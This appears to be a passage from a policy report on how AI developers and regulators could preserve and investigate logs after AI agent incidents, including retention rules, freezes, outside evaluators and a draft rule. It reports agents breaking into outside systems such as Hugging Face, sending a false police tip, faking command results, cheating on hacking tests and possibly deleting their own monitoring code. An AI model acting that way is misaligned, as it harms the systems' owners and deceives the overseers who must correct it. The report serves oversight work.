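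| Event | Discovery | Delay | After 30 days | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July 11–13 | July 20 | 7–9 days | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| An OpenAI agent posts the first message, May 12 | July 20 | 69 days | Gone | Kept | Kept |
| OpenAI's AI enters an Australian Medicare portal, June 18 | August | 44–74 days | Gone | Kept | Kept |
| Claude sends a false police tip, July 18 | September 28 | 72 days | Gone | Kept | Kept |
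| Claude's earliest break-in of the first three, April | July 24 | 85–114 days | Gone | Kept | Kept |
| Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system, January | August | 182–242 days | Gone | Gone | Kept |

Under a 30-day rule, five of the six records could have been deleted before anyone looked for them. This would probably have been lawful, since a US company may usually delete records until it expects a lawsuit. A six-month rule would have kept all but the January transcript. Even if that run took place on January 31, the six months would have ended on July 31, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

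Any of the three retention periods looks long enough to preserve the record of the attack, but only if the company stops deleting transcripts once it discovers the incident. Otherwise, the last transcripts of the attack would have expired on August 12, three days before METR's investigators returned to OpenAI to read the fuller set.

Six events are a small sample, and a biased one because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found, which may well include those with the longest delays. A search of old logs also can't find anything older than the oldest log, so a company that deletes its logs after 30 days will never discover a seven-month-old break-in this way. Keeping logs for two years passes the test but may still be too short.

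### A default period, extended by an incident

Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts*, written for companies that use its toolkit for managing agents, requires them to keep audit log entries for three years and incident reports for five. They may not delete records during an active investigation, and must keep them for another year after it ends. When they delete something, they must record what they deleted, when, and who did it.

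This eases the problem of custody, because the custodian no longer decides case by case what to save. The company running the agent would pay for storage, but text is cheap to store. The shorter period for other evidence is the weak point. Microsoft sets a 90-day period for snapshots of an agent's session unless an investigation is under way, which would have been too short for the January break-in and possibly for those in April. An extension can't help until somebody starts an investigation, so the default period has to be long enough without one.

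Ezell and colleagues propose keeping logs longer where agents have risky tools, which would concentrate the extra storage on the runs most likely to matter. Logs from an agent that can change the online shop's live database would be kept longer than logs from one that only answers questions about delivery times. But companies often misjudge what their agents can reach. OpenAI meant its test agents to install packages and nothing more, and Anthropic believed its agents had no internet access. A custodian would do better to classify a run by what the agent could do if its isolation failed, which would make every hacking test high-risk.

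Privacy and security risks are a strong objection to keeping customers' transcripts for two years. The objection is weaker for transcripts of a developer's own tests, which usually contain little personal data, although the transcript of a successful break-in may contain the victim's data. The long delays in the table mostly come from developers' own runs, so a rule could set a two-year retention period for those and a shorter one for customers' runs.

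Companies might also respond to a retention rule by logging less, especially if a log could be used to prove what they knew. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would make a developer liable for failing to take reasonable precautions if it "knew, or had reason to know" that its agent could hack. A company that reads its transcripts carefully is more likely to know. The words "had reason to know" reduce the advantage of not looking but don't remove it, because a plaintiff would still need evidence. A retention rule therefore has to specify what a log must contain and penalize missing records whether or not they would have been damaging, as the SEC does with brokers.

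### Freezing the logs and the model

Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI cite airlines' duty to preserve wreckage when they argue for a similar system for AI incidents. An agent's equivalent of wreckage would include the machines it used and the model it ran on.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, explains why investigating an incident may require the model as well as the log. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors its actions. If it was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it removed the monitoring deliberately, it will find a way around the filter, and the company will need stronger and more expensive safeguards. The same log could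 fit both explanations, so investigators may have to run the model again under different conditions to find out which is right.

When Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, he complained in a letter that METR's team could not query the internal model behind 95% of the attack activity, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). OpenAI had preserved that model, but preserving evidence does not by itself give investigators a right to examine it.

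The developer would pay for a freeze, and most of the money would go toward keeping the model usable and safe from theft. A freeze could also conflict with containment, but in most cases staff can disconnect a compromised machine, copy its disk and then wipe it. This takes time, but the machine can do no more damage once it is switched off.

### A copy outside the company

Even after a log is frozen, the company it may incriminate still holds it. An outside copy would reduce that company's control over the evidence. An AI developer could deposit the logs of its high-risk runs with an outside company, much as US brokers may appoint one to retrieve their records for regulators. The developer would presumably pay for the service and pass some of the cost on to customers.

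The outside custodian would also be an attractive target for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but a custodian holding the transcripts of every major developer would attract more capable attackers.

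If the outside company stored only encrypted logs and a regulator held the keys, a thief would have to break into both to read them. For most ordinary runs, a daily hash of the logs would be enough to expose later changes.

### Investigations led or reviewed by outsiders

On July 28, 2026, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a broader proposal for investigating agents' misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would systematically record incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, with outside researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it thoroughly.

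The researchers could run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They could also use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour, which might show that the developer had accidentally rewarded it. To investigate further, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. This would test causes much better than reading an agent's stated reasons, but it would require retraining a model, which is expensive.

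This is much more access than METR's team had at OpenAI in August, so the proposal would address both custody and secrecy more fully.

Staff time is a bigger obstacle. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Its Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents at major developers. If three people spent two months on each, the work would take 22 person-years, which is one reason to reserve full investigations for the worst cases.

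Hiring may be a bigger constraint than money. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly for investigating incidents. But Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. AI readers can cover some of the shortfall, but people still have to check their work.

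If outsiders publish harsh findings, companies may stop inviting them. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack took this risk into account when drafting their report. The risk is a good reason to use moderate language and give the company a chance to correct errors. It also shows the weakness of access that depends on an invitation, because a company with a bad incident has the strongest reason to refuse an investigation.

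Companies also object that publishing reasoning traces would help competitors, but this objection doesn't apply to letting investigators read them. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* proposes sharing information according to each recipient's role. The public would learn whether the company had paused access, why there was an investigation, who was conducting it and when to expect an update, while evaluators and officials would receive much more. This would work best if the investigators, rather than the company, decided which details were safe to publish.

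### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei proposed that developers place outside evaluators inside their companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do so. An evaluator already inside the company does not have to wait for an invitation after an incident, and may also find incidents the company has missed, which would shorten the delays in the table.

Anthropic has set up three levels of access for evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator at the highest level in October.

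OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert its safeguards during internal use, which old transcripts could help answer. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

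Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers would know that something is missing. This restriction on publishing makes documents and logs more important, because a log could let Apollo establish a fact without OpenAI's confirmation.

Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, colleagues could reasonably conclude that such conversations are risky. An evaluator with direct access to the logs would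 depend less on employees' willingness to talk.

Who should pay is also unsettled. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly and has discussed having non-profits use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Non-profits with their own funding avoid that conflict but still need the company's permission to enter. A levy on all large developers, paid into a fund they do not control, would avoid direct payments from companies to their evaluators.

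Evaluators with more access also have more to read. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He notes that large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have teams of resident examiners. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the Senate that agents often do too much too quickly for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI to monitor other AI (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

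Six people can't review everything, as Krell says, but they don't need to in order to provide a useful check on the company's own search. They can check whether the company's filters catch incidents planted as a test, read a sample of what the filters reject, and follow up the most suspicious runs. These checks could never prove that nothing was missing.

### A public investigator

None of these voluntary arrangements lets an outsider force a company to hand over a log. Even House members, who asked OpenAI for its internal logs of the Hugging Face incident by August 24, received only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The magazine is not a neutral observer, because its parent organization has sued OpenAI over copyright, but the dates are specific enough to check.

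Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in September to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, describes a board of five members, no more than three from one party, with engineers and forensic experts on its staff. It could issue subpoenas and investigate near misses as well as completed attacks, but it would not assign fault or liability. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* adds that the board would have to publish its findings and that people could report near misses to it voluntarily and anonymously.

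The bill might not cover the attack that prompted it. Johnson says the board would cover hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face is not clearly either. ExecutiveGov describes a broader scope that includes other non-federal systems, "particularly" those supporting critical infrastructure. The online shop's missing addresses would be too minor under either description.

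Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in experts such as METR. To protect developers, they would let it investigate only after a clearly defined trigger, limit each investigation to that incident, and give certain confidential information legal protection. One agency would take priority so that a company did not face overlapping inquiries.

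A public investigator is the most direct answer to the problem of custody, because the company could no longer choose the investigators, the dates or the data. The investigators could also be candid more easily, since they would not need the company to invite them back. Taxpayers would pay for the staff, and the company would pay to produce the records.

But a subpoena can't recover a deleted transcript, so the board would also need a rule requiring logs to be kept before an incident. Neither account of Markey's bill mentions one. The board would need political protection too. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the 2023 theft of government email, had no subpoena power, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so Markey's bill is unlikely to become law soon.

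### Cleared reviewers for classified logs

Only reviewers with security clearances could read the logs of a model on a military network. OpenAI's cleared engineers are the closest existing example, but they work for the developer.

A better arrangement would be a small permanent team under the Defense Department's inspector general, with technical advisers from outside the department. The team would read transcripts on government premises and tell the developer only what kind of failure had occurred, such as a misread document or an ignored instruction. This would let the developer correct the model without learning where a raid took place. The government would pay for the team and would have to clear the advisers well before an incident, because vetting can take many months.

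This would reduce the secrecy problem but not solve it, because the Secretary of Defense could still block an inquiry on national security grounds and the public would have to trust a summary it could not check. A sensible minimum would be for the agency to keep the log for as long as an inspector general or congressional committee might need it, even if nobody outside government ever reads it.

### A specimen rule

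The following hypothetical rule combines several of these proposals and assumes that a public investigator exists.

1. The rule covers any agent that can run commands or change data on other systems, or that could do so if its isolation failed. It applies to tests, training and internal use as well as to customers' runs.
2. The custodian keeps the full action log, including the reasoning trace and the exact time of each action, and a list of the agent's network connections. The period is two years for a developer's own runs and six months for customers' runs. Under a zero data retention contract, the customer keeps the log, and the developer decrypts the reasoning trace if the investigator asks.
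3. Every day, a developer sends an outside body the number of new transcripts from its own runs and a hash that commits it to their contents.
4. If there is reason to believe that an agent has entered a system, account or network without permission, the custodian stops deletion within 24 hours. The freeze covers all runs that used the same model, task set or shared server, starting 90 days before the first known sign. It also covers the model, the scaffolding and the affected machines. Staff copy those machines before wiping them.
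5. The custodian notifies the investigator within five days of the freeze. The investigator may read everything in it, choose samples and run the model in isolation. The custodian pays for storage and computing, and the government pays the investigators.
6. The investigator publishes its findings without assigning fault. It decides what to withhold to protect privacy, security or trade secrets, and describes each omission.
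7. The freeze ends one year after the investigation. Losing a record that the rule covers is an offence, whatever the record contained.

In the Hugging Face case, the freeze would have started by May 27, the day after an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using internet access the company did not allow. It would have reached back to February 25, well before the first message of May 12. OpenAI would have had to notify the investigator by June 1, almost six weeks before the break-in. The investigator might not have acted in time, but someone outside OpenAI would have known about the problem.

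The rule would also have filled most of the gaps METR's team reported. The investigators would have received the earlier message board and its transcripts, with exact times. They could have drawn samples from the complete set instead of depending on OpenAI's first search. They could also have run the research model without the warning about forbidden methods to see whether it still joined the attack. During the July cleanup, OpenAI's staff would have had to copy the compromised machines before reinstalling them.

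The cost of storage depends on how much the freeze covers. Wijk and colleagues report that the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, and each produced as much text as assumed earlier for METR's set, storing the transcripts would cost about $14 a month. Adding one 50-gigabyte snapshot of each agent's machine would raise that to about $35,000 a month, so the rule requires copies only of affected machines.

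Some evidence would still be unavailable. The rule would not have stopped agents from faking command results, and it would not have covered the rented sandbox from which they attacked Hugging Face, because the sandbox's owner was not running an agent.

The rule would also work only if OpenAI's staff treated what they saw on May 26 as a trigger. A month later, on-call staff correctly identified the message board and still advised against stopping the run. The specimen rule therefore makes any unauthorized access a trigger, however minor it seems. Agents in hacking tests cheat so often that such a low threshold might keep a developer's test logs frozen almost permanently. Storing text from tests that long would be affordable, but the same threshold could cause customers' transcripts to be kept indefinitely despite a six-month limit.
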